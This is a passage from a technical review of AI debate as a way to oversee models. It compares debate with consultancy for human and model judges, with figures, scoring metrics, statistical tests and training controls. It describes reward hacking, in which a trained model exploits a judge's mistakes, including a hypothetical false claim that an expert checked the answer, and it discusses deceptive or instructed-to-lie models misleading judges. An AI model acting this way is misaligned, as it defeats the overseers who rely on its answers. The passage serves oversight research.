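The number of comparisons in which debate helps also depends on the control. Elasky and colleagues wrote that debate helped in five of eight comparisons against consultancy and had no effect on "the other two", but they listed three failures: gpt-oss on programming, and the smaller Qwen pair on programming and mathematics. They probably counted two pairs of models instead of three comparisons. Against the answer-only control, debate gains about 5 to 19 points in the four comparisons with the larger Qwen pair, Gemini and Opus, and no more than one point in any of the four with gpt-oss and the smaller Qwen pair.

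## Human and model judges who start with a belief

An overseer usually starts with an opinion, which may be wrong, whereas judges in the hidden-text experiments had no opinion about the plot of a story they had not read. To study judges who start with a belief, researchers ask each one for an answer, show them a debate or a consultancy, and ask again. The first answer is a direct answer, so each judge serves as their own single-shot control.

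### Asking the same judge twice

Asking each judge for an answer before and after the debate shows how many verdicts improved and how many got worse. A correction is a wrong first answer that the judge replaces with the right one, and a corruption is the reverse. The uplift over the first answer is the percentage of judgements corrected minus the percentage corrupted. An uplift of 5 points could therefore mean that debate corrected 5% of judgements and corrupted none, or that it corrected 30% and corrupted 25%.

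The design also has two weaknesses. Judges who have committed to an answer may stick to it (anchoring), which can hide an effect the debate would have had on someone who had not yet answered. Regression to the mean can also create the appearance of an effect when there is none. Some first answers are guesses, and a group that guessed unluckily will tend to do better the second time even if it has learned nothing. A group that answered twice with nothing in between would show how large this effect is, but the main experiments compare debate with consultancy instead.

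### Debate about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues used this design with 507 people. They wrote 100 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror-image molecules and exascale computing. Each person first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers called people who chose the true statement "grounded" and the others "erroneous", and kept the two groups about the same size.

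The person then chose between two specific claims, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research into them. After reading three rounds of argument from Claude Opus 4.5, they chose between the same two claims again. Nobody judged more than one debate or consultancy.

| Judges | People | Right before | Right after | Corrections | Corruptions |
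|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| Debate, grounded | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 12.8% | 4.3% |
| Debate, erroneous | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 28.9% | 4.4% |
| Assigned consultancy, all | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| Assigned consultancy, grounded | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 22.9% |
| Assigned consultancy, erroneous | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% | 18.8% | 21.9% |

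The overall gain from debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the small loss from consultancy was not. None of the changes within the grounded or erroneous groups was significant.

These figures give two estimates of debate's uplift over consultancy. The difference between the changes is

(57.6 − 41.3) − (48.75 − 51.25) = 16.3 + 2.5 = 18.8 points

and the difference in final accuracy is

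57.6 − 48.75 = 8.9 points

The two estimates disagree because the debate group's initial accuracy was about ten points lower. Nobody had read any arguments yet, so the gap must come from who took part, which claims they received, or luck. A group that starts low has more errors to correct and fewer right answers to lose, which inflates the first estimate. The second estimate doesn't adjust for the lower start, so it may be too small.

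One way to allow for this is to separate right first answers from wrong ones. After debate, judges corrected 19 of 54 wrong answers (35%) and abandoned 4 of 38 right ones (11%). After consultancy, they corrected 16 of 39 wrong answers (41%) and abandoned 18 of 41 right ones (44%). At those rates, judges who started at 50% accuracy would gain about 12 percentage points from debate and lose about 1 from consultancy, a difference of about 14.

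The consultant therefore corrected errors at least as often as the debaters did. Debate did better because far more people kept their right answers. The people who changed their minds after consultancy split almost evenly between moving to the right answer and moving to the wrong one, as they would if they had followed an adviser who was wrong half the time. They also became much more confident, from an average of 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, without becoming more accurate.

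Luck probably explains part of the 16-point gain from debate. If the 23 people who changed their answers had done so without regard to the truth, there would have been about 13 or 14 corrections and 9 or 10 corruptions, for a gain of about 4 points. The actual split, 19 corrections to 4 corruptions, was much more favourable. Another 232 people read debates in the same way before taking part in group discussions, and their accuracy started close to 50%. Across all 324 people who answered the same question before and after a debate, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, and this gain of about 10 points is a better estimate than 16.

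Carro and colleagues describe tests for comparing protocols, but for human judges they report only a comparison between two forms of debate, not one between debate and consultancy. A rough calculation from their counts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 36 points for the 18.8-point difference, and −6 to 24 for the 8.9-point difference. A significant gain under one protocol and a non-significant loss under the other are weaker evidence than a significant difference between the protocols. The presence of an opponent was also not the only difference between the protocols. People questioned the consultant live but read a finished debate, which contained about twice as much argument.

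The other form of debate provides a partial check on anchoring. After the debate, 89 people answered a different question on the same general topic, so they had no earlier answer to defend. They were right 58.4% of the time, which is close to the 57.6% in the main condition but not significantly above chance.

### COVID-19 and climate claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied judgements about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have firm views. They surveyed 650 people and selected 34 with mainstream beliefs and 34 sceptics as judges. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, in 448 debate sessions and 448 sessions of assigned consultancy. GPT-4o argued every side and had reference sources to cite, so there was also an information gap between it and the judges.

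| Judges | Debate: before → after | Consultancy: before → after | Difference in final accuracy | Difference in changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 | 8.3 |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points over judges' first answers among both mainstream judges and sceptics, although Rahman and colleagues conclude that it helped mainstream judges most. They cite debate's 15.2-point lead over consultancy among mainstream judges. The lead among sceptics was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.2). The leads differ because consultancy lowered accuracy among mainstream judges and raised it among sceptics. When a consultant wrongly contradicted a judge who had started with the right answer, mainstream judges gave up that answer 60% of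 the time and sceptics 39%.

Among mainstream judges, debate and consultancy each led to a wrong answer being corrected in about 15% of sessions. Judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of sessions with debate and 22.9% with consultancy. The experiment on unfamiliar science showed the same pattern, which also held among judges who started more than 70% confident. Those judges abandoned 13% of their right answers after debate and 27% after consultancy, while the small difference in how many wrong answers they corrected could be due to chance.

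The sceptics' first answers were almost as accurate as those of mainstream judges, so their general outlook did not often lead them to the wrong answer on these claims. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how debate affects people with strong opinions than of how it affects people whose opinions have misled them. All 896 sessions came from 68 people, so one person's habits could influence many results.

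The version published at the NeurIPS conference added climate-change claims. Rahman and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The 10-point gain matches the COVID-19 result.

### People who know that the model is usually right

People who believe an AI system knows more than they do may accept its answer and then notice only the evidence that supports it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this by telling people that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

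In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions about law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. They then chatted with GPT-3.5 Turbo and answered again. The researchers had picked the questions so that the model's own answer was right on three of the four. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the chat, much as in double consultancy.

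Participants' accuracy rose 16 points from their first answer, from 55% to 71%. But they would have scored significantly higher, 75%, by always accepting the model's own answer. A judge's first answer is therefore not a sufficient control when the adviser chooses its own side, because any accuracy the judge gains by deferring is counted as an effect of the protocol.

Reading both arguments made people defer less to the model. The odds they gave to its answer rose about threefold after the chat, compared with fivefold for people who had not read the arguments. They were also more accurate on questions that the model got wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that analysis. Final accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, but the improvement from first to last answer did not differ significantly between the groups.

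Participants ended with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model had switched to the right answer during the chat. In 40, participants had caught the model in a contradiction, worked out the answer from what it told them, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions may not work against a model that is consistently wrong or deliberately deceptive.

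The second study tested open consultancy with 106 freelancers, who answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they gave a first answer, read GPT-4's answer with its reasoning, and spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list from GPT-4 of points to look up to check its answer. The list did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones.

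These results are less encouraging than a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with a model did better than people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, a strategy that works only while people can answer some questions that the model cannot.

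### Model judges with and without an assigned belief

Carro and colleagues repeated their experiment with model judges. When not told what to believe, the larger models were right on about 85% to 93% of the claims before reading any argument, probably because the facts were in their training data. The last two columns of this table, calculated from the published percentages, show what happened to wrong and right first answers.

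| Judge and protocol | Before → after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% → 90.4% | 43% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% → 96.0% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8% → 91.3% | 63% | 6% |
| GPT-4o, debate | 86.4% → 84.8% | 30% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% → 78.9% | 18% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 84.4% → 76.6% | 23% | 14% |

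Among the debate results, only GPT-5.2's gain was significant (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4 lost accuracy under both protocols, but only the loss with consultancy was significant (p = 0.041, versus p = 0.068 with debate). Its final scores did not differ significantly between the two protocols.

Debate changed about a tenth of Claude's right answers to wrong ones, the same share as for human judges, though it corrected fewer of Claude's errors. A judge who started at 85% accuracy and responded to debate exactly as the people in the main condition did would still lose about 4 points, because so many of its initial answers were right. Claude's loss therefore does not show that it handles arguments much worse than people do.

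The instructions may also have contributed. The prompt that Carro and colleagues printed for the verdict after a debate includes the judge's earlier answer, which encourages anchoring, and an instruction not to rely on general knowledge. The prompt for the first answer lacks that instruction. If the judges without an assigned belief received the same prompts, they may have lost some accuracy because they were told to ignore what they knew.

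The researchers told models to hold either the true or the false general belief and to respond from that perspective, so that some judges would start out wrong.

| Judge and protocol | True belief: before → after | False belief: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 92.0% → 75.0% | 11.0% → 21.0% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
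| GPT-4o, debate | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |

Debate moved Claude and GPT-5.2 further towards whichever belief they had been given, while consultancy moved Claude away from it. The effect of debate barely shows in Claude's overall accuracy, which fell only from 52.3% to 50.8%. Human judges with a false belief moved towards the truth instead. But people can abandon a belief freely, whereas the models were told both to keep to an assigned perspective and to revise it for sufficiently strong reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of these results may reflect how the models handled conflicting instructions.

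Debate did not significantly help any of the three small open models, with or without an assigned belief. It lowered Gemma 3 4B's accuracy from 72.3% to 47.5% when the model had no assigned belief. The order of the arguments caused much of the harm. Llama 3.1 8B was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true claim came first and 42.4% when it came second, so its average of about 63% mostly reflects a bias toward the first argument.

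### Panels of judges

After the experiment, Carro and colleagues also put people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and took each group's majority verdict. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it, a gain of 19.4 points, compared with 13 points for individuals.

Voting can produce the extra gain without anyone judging better. If three independent judges are each right with probability p, their majority is right with probability

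p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

When p rises from 0.45 to 0.58, the expected accuracy of the majority vote rises from about 43% to 62%, almost exactly as observed. Majority voting amplifies any change in p that crosses 50%, and it lowers accuracy when p is below 50%. Weighting votes by confidence gave a similar gain, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Discussing the debate did not measurably improve people's accuracy. Among people who talked in small groups after reading a debate, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among people who discussed the debate with two models, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance.

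Model judges with assigned beliefs were more likely to change their answers during discussion if they were outnumbered. In panels of three copies of Claude, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. Requiring these panels to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn at random from five models. Those judges also had different demographic personas, so either kind of variety could explain the improvement. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven had no significant effect on final accuracy.

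### Using model judges in place of people

Model judges are much cheaper than people, and in some experiments they score about the same. On the COVID-19 claims, Rahman and colleagues found that people were right 70.1% of the time after debate and model judges 69.8%. Models given human-like personas scored 78.5%, and the researchers think such models could help supervise advanced AI. But uplift also depends on how often each judge was right before the debate, so judges with similar final accuracy may have improved by different amounts.

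The best argument for using model judges in place of human ones comes from debates about stories the judges could not read. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, human and model judges gained almost the same amount from these debates, about 28 points. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. A model and a person are in much the same position when neither has seen the story.

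That similarity disappears when the model already knows the facts. On the unfamiliar science claims, people started near 50% accuracy and the larger models near 90%, and debate changed accuracy by between +5.6 and −6.3 points, depending on the model. Assigning a model false beliefs lowers its starting accuracy. But two of the five larger models then moved away from the truth, while people with false beliefs moved towards it, and no single model's result would have predicted the human one.

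Model judges are therefore useful for testing a protocol cheaply before recruiting people, particularly with hidden texts, but measuring how much debate helps a human overseer requires human judges. If the overseer will itself be a model, as in training with AI feedback, researchers should test that specific model, because GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started at about the same accuracy but responded to the same debates in opposite ways.

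## Calculating uplift: base rates, scores and statistical tests

Uplift depends on both the control and how the experimenter scores the judge. When two debaters defend opposite answers and each side is correct equally often, accuracy is usually an adequate score, because a judge who always picks the same side scores 50%. When the judge labels a single proposed answer right or wrong, the score also depends on the base rate, which is the share of proposed answers that are right.

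### Four scores for one judge

A verdict on a proposed answer has four possible outcomes:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Answer is wrong | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

The true positive rate, TPR = TP/(TP + FN), is the share of right answers that the judge accepts. The false positive rate, FPR = FP/(FP + TN), is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. With N verdicts in all,

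accuracy = (TP + TN) / N

balanced accuracy = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2

macro-F1 = ½ [2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) + 2TN/(2TN + FP + FN)]

Youden's J = TPR − FPR

Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones. It contains the same information as Youden's J, because J = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. When half the proposed answers are right, balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy.

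Suppose an adviser is right on 608 of 1,000 questions and the judge always agrees. Then TP = 608, FP = 392, and the other two counts are zero:

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 608/1,000 | 0.608 |
| Balanced accuracy | (1 + 0)/2 | 0.50 |
| Macro-F1 | ½ (1,216/1,608 + 0) | 0.378 |
| Youden's J | 1 − 1 | 0 |

This judge does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy and J are both at chance level, while its accuracy reflects the adviser's skill rather than its own. Its macro-F1 is low, but the value of 0.378 is hard to interpret because a guessing judge has no fixed macro-F1.

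Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend that score for choosing between AI judges. Their argument starts from what a judge reports about a model. If a share x of the model's answers is right, the judge accepts a share

y = TPR · x + FPR · (1 − x)

so when two models differ in true accuracy by Δx, the judge reports a difference of J · Δx. A judge with a J of 0.3 shrinks a ten-point improvement to three points. This holds only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models.

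The choice of score can change which judge looks better. In an example from Collot and colleagues, 8.3% of 1,000 responses break a rule. One judge catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the acceptable responses, and another catches 57% and clears 92%. The second judge has the higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) and macro-F1 (0.71 against 0.68), but the first has the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75).

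*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* uses a fifth score, the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures the correlation between verdicts and the truth. It is calculated from all four outcomes, and an uneven base rate distorts it less than it distorts accuracy. None of these scores shows which kind of error a judge makes, so experimenters should also report the two error rates, especially if they consider false endorsements worse than false rejections.

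### The dispute over macro-F1

Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1 in their proposer–critic experiments because consultancy makes judges more likely to agree with the proposer, and that habit alone can raise their accuracy. Julian Michael objected in a 2026 comment that macro-F1 could favour debate, because balanced verdicts score higher on it even when they are random. Debate could therefore raise a judge's macro-F1 just by making it say "correct" less often, without making it better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

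To see the size of the effect, let b be the share of answers that are right and p the share that a guessing judge calls "correct". Over many verdicts its score approaches

macro-F1 = bp/(b + p) + (1 − b)(1 − p)/(2 − b − p)

On an evenly split set, a judge who says "correct" half the time scores 0.50, and one who says it 90% of the time scores about 0.40, though both have a J of zero. Michael's comment gave 0.18 for the second judge, which overstates the drop, but he was right that the score falls.

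Elasky replied with the example of a judge who always agrees with an adviser who is right 60.8% of the time, and described Opus 4.5 after consultancy as such a judge. That description is inconsistent with the preprint's error rates, since Opus 4.5 rejected about 30% of the wrong answers. But Elasky accepted that macro-F1 depends on how often a judge says "correct", and calculated how much this had affected the results.

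For the larger Qwen pair on programming, 73.7% of the proposed programs were right. The judge said "correct" 86.4% of the time after consultancy and 79.0% after debate. A judge who guessed "correct" at those rates would score 0.487 and 0.498, so the more even split of verdicts after debate accounts for about 1 of the 14 points of uplift. Applying the same formula to the published error rates for the visual puzzles gives about 1.5 of 14.0 points for Gemini and 2.2 of 15.7 for Opus.

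Elasky also recalculated debate's uplift over open consultancy with other scores. All figures are in points, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Debater / judge | Macro-F1 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B, programming | +14.0 | +7.6 | +14.3 [10.8, 17.5] |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash, puzzles | +14.0 | +10.8 | +14.0 [6.3, 22.1] |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5, puzzles | +15.7 | +10.9 | +13.1 [4.8, 21.2] |
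| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B, mathematics | +15.5 | +2.5 | +6.3 [3.2, 9.5] |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B, mathematics | +6.4 | +5.0 | +5.8 [2.6, 9.2] |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, mathematics | +3.4 | +1.5 | +2.3 [−0.8, 5.2] |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B, programming | +1.4 | +1.3 | +1.1 [−1.1, 3.1] |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, programming | −0.2 | +0.6 | −0.7 [−3.9, 2.4] |

The uplift in Youden's J is twice the uplift in balanced accuracy, so the two always agree on which results are significant. The first five comparisons significantly favour debate on accuracy, balanced accuracy and J, while the last three don't significantly favour it on any of these measures. Michael's objection therefore doesn't overturn the finding that debate beat consultancy in those first five comparisons.

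The choice of score affects the size of one result. On mathematics, the larger Qwen pair gained 15.5 points of macro-F1 but only 6.3 of balanced accuracy and 2.5 of accuracy. Macro-F1 can magnify an improvement when wrong answers are uncommon and the judge initially catches very few of them. For example, if a judge accepts all of 800 right answers and goes from rejecting 10 of 200 wrong answers to rejecting 40, accuracy rises by 3 points, balanced accuracy by 7.5 and macro-F1 by 12.7.

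The reply compared debate only with consultancy. Debate's uplift in balanced accuracy over the answer-only control can be calculated from the error rates that Elasky and colleagues published for programming and puzzles. It is about 17 points for the larger Qwen pair, 15 for Gemini and 13 for Opus, and slightly below zero for gpt-oss and the smaller Qwen pair. The three successes and two failures are therefore the same under either score and either control.

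### Paying an agent for truth or falsehood

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that judge accuracy is the wrong target for comparing protocols. Its example is OpenTrust, a hypothetical protocol in which an AI agent chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer on over 90% of a sample of GSM8K problems, so OpenTrust would score above most protocols with a weak judge, although it involves no oversight.

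They also consider the judge working alone and assigned consultancy weak controls, so beating either may show little about whether a protocol rewards honesty.

Their alternative, the agent score difference (ASD), measures what an agent earns for arguing the truth minus what it earns for arguing the falsehood. The experimenter runs the protocol twice on each question, once with the agent defending the true answer and once with it defending the false one. Each time, the judge gives a probability to the answer the agent defended. Then

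ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

If the judge believes the truthful agent with probability 0.8 and the lying agent with probability 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1, so the ASD is zero.

In a simultaneous debate between identical debaters, the two runs produce the same transcript, so p(false) = 1 − p(true) and the ASD is just another measure of how well the judge did. In consultancy the transcripts differ, and the ASD can be calculated without assuming how often the adviser would lie.

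For their experiment, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues replaced the logarithms with a squared-error score, because a logarithm becomes infinite if the judge gives an answer zero probability. Their formula simplifies to 2[p(true) − p(false)], which ranges from −2 to 2. If the judge gave only all-or-nothing verdicts, the average score would be twice Youden's J.

They tested it on 100 GSM8K problems, for which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote plausible wrong solutions. GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The last column below is half the ASD, the gap between the judge's average belief in the truthful agent and in the lying one.

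| Protocol | ASD | Gap in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.235 | 62 points |
| One argument, no questions | 1.229 | 61 points |
| Consultancy with questions, four versions | 0.283 to 0.367 | 14 to 18 points |
| Debate, four versions | 1.366 to 1.423 | 68 to 71 points |

Debate scored highest, but it beat the judge working alone by much less than it beat consultancy. In the simultaneous debates, the judge gave the right answer an average probability of about 85%, compared with 81% when working alone. A difference this small on 100 questions is weak evidence, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call the experiment small and demonstrative.

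They attribute consultancy's low score to the judge's questions, which they think gave the consultant more opportunity to mislead the judge, but the questions may not be the only cause. Khan and colleagues' model judges became more accurate with more rounds of consultancy. The instructions for consultancy and for a single argument also differed. The consultant's instructions were to answer questions with the sole aim of convincing the judge, while the prompt for a single argument mentioned an opponent arguing for the other answer.

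The ASD also relies on models that lie because they are instructed to, and a model that had learned to deceive might lie more convincingly. A good average can hide questions on which lying works better than telling the truth. An agent that chose its own answer could lie on only those questions, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases too.

### How many judgements a comparison needs

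Any of these scores will vary by chance. An experiment's power is its probability of detecting a difference that really exists. For independent judgements in two arms with true accuracies p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each arm for 80% power, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

To tell 75% from 70%,

n = 7.85 × (0.1875 + 0.21) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,250

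or about 2,500 judgements in total. Telling 75% from 65% takes only about 330 per arm. Carro and colleagues had 92 people judge debates and 80 judge consultancies, enough to detect a difference in final accuracy of about 21 points reliably.

Using the same questions in every arm reduces the number required. Some questions are hard under any protocol, and comparing results question by question stops that variation from obscuring the difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing these paired differences whenever two models answer the same questions, and the same reasoning applies to one judge under two protocols. If d is the share of questions on which the judge is right under one protocol and wrong under the other, the number of questions needed to detect a difference δ is about

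n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

| Questions with different results | Questions needed to detect 5 points |
|---|---|
| 40% | About 1,250 |
| 25% | About 780 |
| 15% | About 460 |

The first row is what we would expect if results at 75% and 70% accuracy were unrelated, so pairing saves nothing there. It saves more as the two protocols agree on more questions. The statistical test must also account for the pairing. Elasky and colleagues randomly resampled their problems 10,000 times, keeping each problem's verdicts under all protocols together, and recalculated the uplift each time. They also held the proposer's answer fixed across conditions, so no protocol had an easier set of answers to judge.

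Judgements may not be independent when several questions come from one story, as in QuALITY, or several verdicts come from one person. Miller found that accounting for shared passages raised the standard error of Anthropic models' scores on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, from 0.44 to 1.34. With m judgements per person and a correlation of ρ between them, the effective sample size is the total number of judgements divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Rahman and colleagues' 896 sessions came from 68 people, about 13 each. If ρ were 0.05, a modest value chosen for illustration, those sessions would carry as much information as about 560 independent ones.

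A model can give different verdicts when it judges the same question again. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, notes that a model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Averaging several verdicts on each question reduces this noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that the noise between runs usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions when two models answer the same set, so averaging can raise statistical power considerably. But counting ten verdicts on one question as ten independent observations makes the result look too precise.

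### Many tests on one experiment

Experiments with several judges, tasks and controls produce many p-values. Thirty tests of protocols that made no difference would still give 1.5 significant results on average at the 5% level. Holm's method corrects for this by comparing the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one is above its threshold.

In the five main comparisons by Elasky and colleagues, the three smallest p-values fall below their respective thresholds of 0.01, 0.0125 and 0.0167. The first two are at most 0.001, and the third, for Opus, is 0.003. The fourth, for gpt-oss, is 0.234 and does not meet its threshold. The researchers ran about 30 comparisons in total and did not correct across all of them, so their secondary results deserve more caution than the main ones.

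Splitting an experiment into parts also reduces statistical power. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical device: anchoring on early information, fallacies, jargon or extra length. When all the devices were analysed together, verdicts moved 8.6 points towards the side that used one (p = 0.002). The estimated effects of individual devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant, even before Holm's correction. The study therefore shows that such devices can sway judges, but doesn't establish which ones do.

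### Speaker order, computation and prompts

A larger sample doesn't remove a bias that affects one arm more than another. Speaker order is one source of such bias. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) found a significant position bias in eight of the models it used to decide legal disputes. Three favoured the party presented first, and five favoured the party presented second.

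Khan and colleagues had the judge rule on each debate in both orders, which cancels a constant preference for one position. With human judges, half can read the debate in one order and half in the other. Liu and colleagues instead fixed the order within each story. The side accusing the real culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so an effect of order would be hard to separate from differences between the stories. In the proposer–critic experiments, the judge always read the critic's speech after the proposer's, so a preference for the last speaker would count as a benefit of the criticism.

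Computation needs matching too. Elasky and colleagues estimated how many tokens each protocol used per problem, here in thousands:

| Debater / judge | Answer-only | Critic's opening only | Open consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B, programming | 21.1 | 30.6 | 38.0 | 60.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash, puzzles | 25.9 | 43.4 | 59.1 | 89.9 |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5, puzzles | 25.1 | 57.2 | 89.6 | 107.9 |

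Full debate used more tokens than consultancy, but the critic's opening alone used 19% to 36% fewer than consultancy and raised the judge's score as much as full debate did. Extra computation therefore cannot explain the critic's advantage over consultancy, even on the puzzles, where the researchers had not tested a second adviser. The answer-only control is still at a disadvantage. With Opus, it used less than half as many tokens as the critic's opening. A fairer version would let the judge check the bare answer several times and take a majority vote.

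Each arm also needs equally well-tuned prompts. Simpler instructions halved the larger Qwen pair's uplift. Elasky and colleagues point out that the original instructions had made the judge more sceptical of the proposer than the critic was. Some of the critic's apparent advantage may therefore have come from its better prompt.

Using the same wording in every arm can still make the comparison unfair, since one wording may suit debate and another the judge working alone. Experimenters can put the same effort into tuning each arm, using questions they leave out of the test. They should also check that their software can still read the judge's verdicts. When gpt-oss received the simpler instructions, the share of readable debate verdicts fell from over 99% to 87%. Counting the unreadable ones as errors lowers debate's score because of a formatting problem, and dropping them may leave an easier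 set of questions.

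## Controls when debate supplies the training signal

Most of the uplifts so far come from experiments in which judges ruled on models that did not change. When the verdicts serve as rewards, training makes the answers the judge accepts more common, whether they are right or wrong. The judge's error rates before training may therefore not hold for the answers it sees later.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human raters of RLHF with an AI judge. Its main weakness is reward hacking, in which the model being trained, called the policy, learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task.

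### Why the controls need training too

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, but accepts 95% of answers, right or wrong, that open by claiming an expert checked them. An untrained model almost never writes such a claim, so an experiment with fixed models would miss the flaw. During training, a model that happens to write the claim gets more reward for repeating it than for solving the problem.

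Debate's uplift could grow during training if the critic exposes misleading claims, or shrink if the critic learns to mislead the judge too. To find out which happens, experimenters have to train the control as well, from the same starting model, with the same judge and a similar amount of computation.

The outcome to compare also changes. A post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* explains that users of the trained model would get only its first answer, with no critic and no judge. For a control c, the uplift from training is therefore

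U(c) = accuracy of the policy trained with debate − accuracy of the policy trained under c

on problems that neither policy trained on, scored with an answer key.

The judge's accuracy matters only because it affects the policy. Suppose 80% of a policy's answers are right, and the judge accepts 30% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. The judge is correct only 43% of the time, but a right answer receives six times the reward of a wrong one on average, so training still favours right answers. The agent score difference described earlier measures this kind of gap in reward.

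### Training with and without a critic

Google DeepMind researchers reported the most direct comparison in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out validation problems. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

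The names of the conditions come from Alice, the proposer, and Bob, the critic:

| Condition | What the judge reads | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | The problem and the proposer's solution | The share of eight verdicts that accept the answer |
| AB | The same, plus a critique | The same share for the proposer, and the remainder for the critic |
| ABA | The same, plus the proposer's rebuttal | As in AB |
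| Verifiable reward | No judge | 1 if the final answer matches the key, otherwise 0 |

If the judge accepts an answer in six of its eight verdicts, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One model plays both roles with different instructions, and its private reasoning is hidden from the judge and the other player. The software picks one turn in each debate, samples several versions of it, continues the debate from each to a verdict, and reinforces the versions that receive higher rewards. In AB, about half of each batch trains the proposer and half the critic.

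Only the last condition uses the answer key as a reward. It serves as an approximate ceiling for training with a judge.

### Reward, accuracy and the Matthews coefficient

The researchers tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

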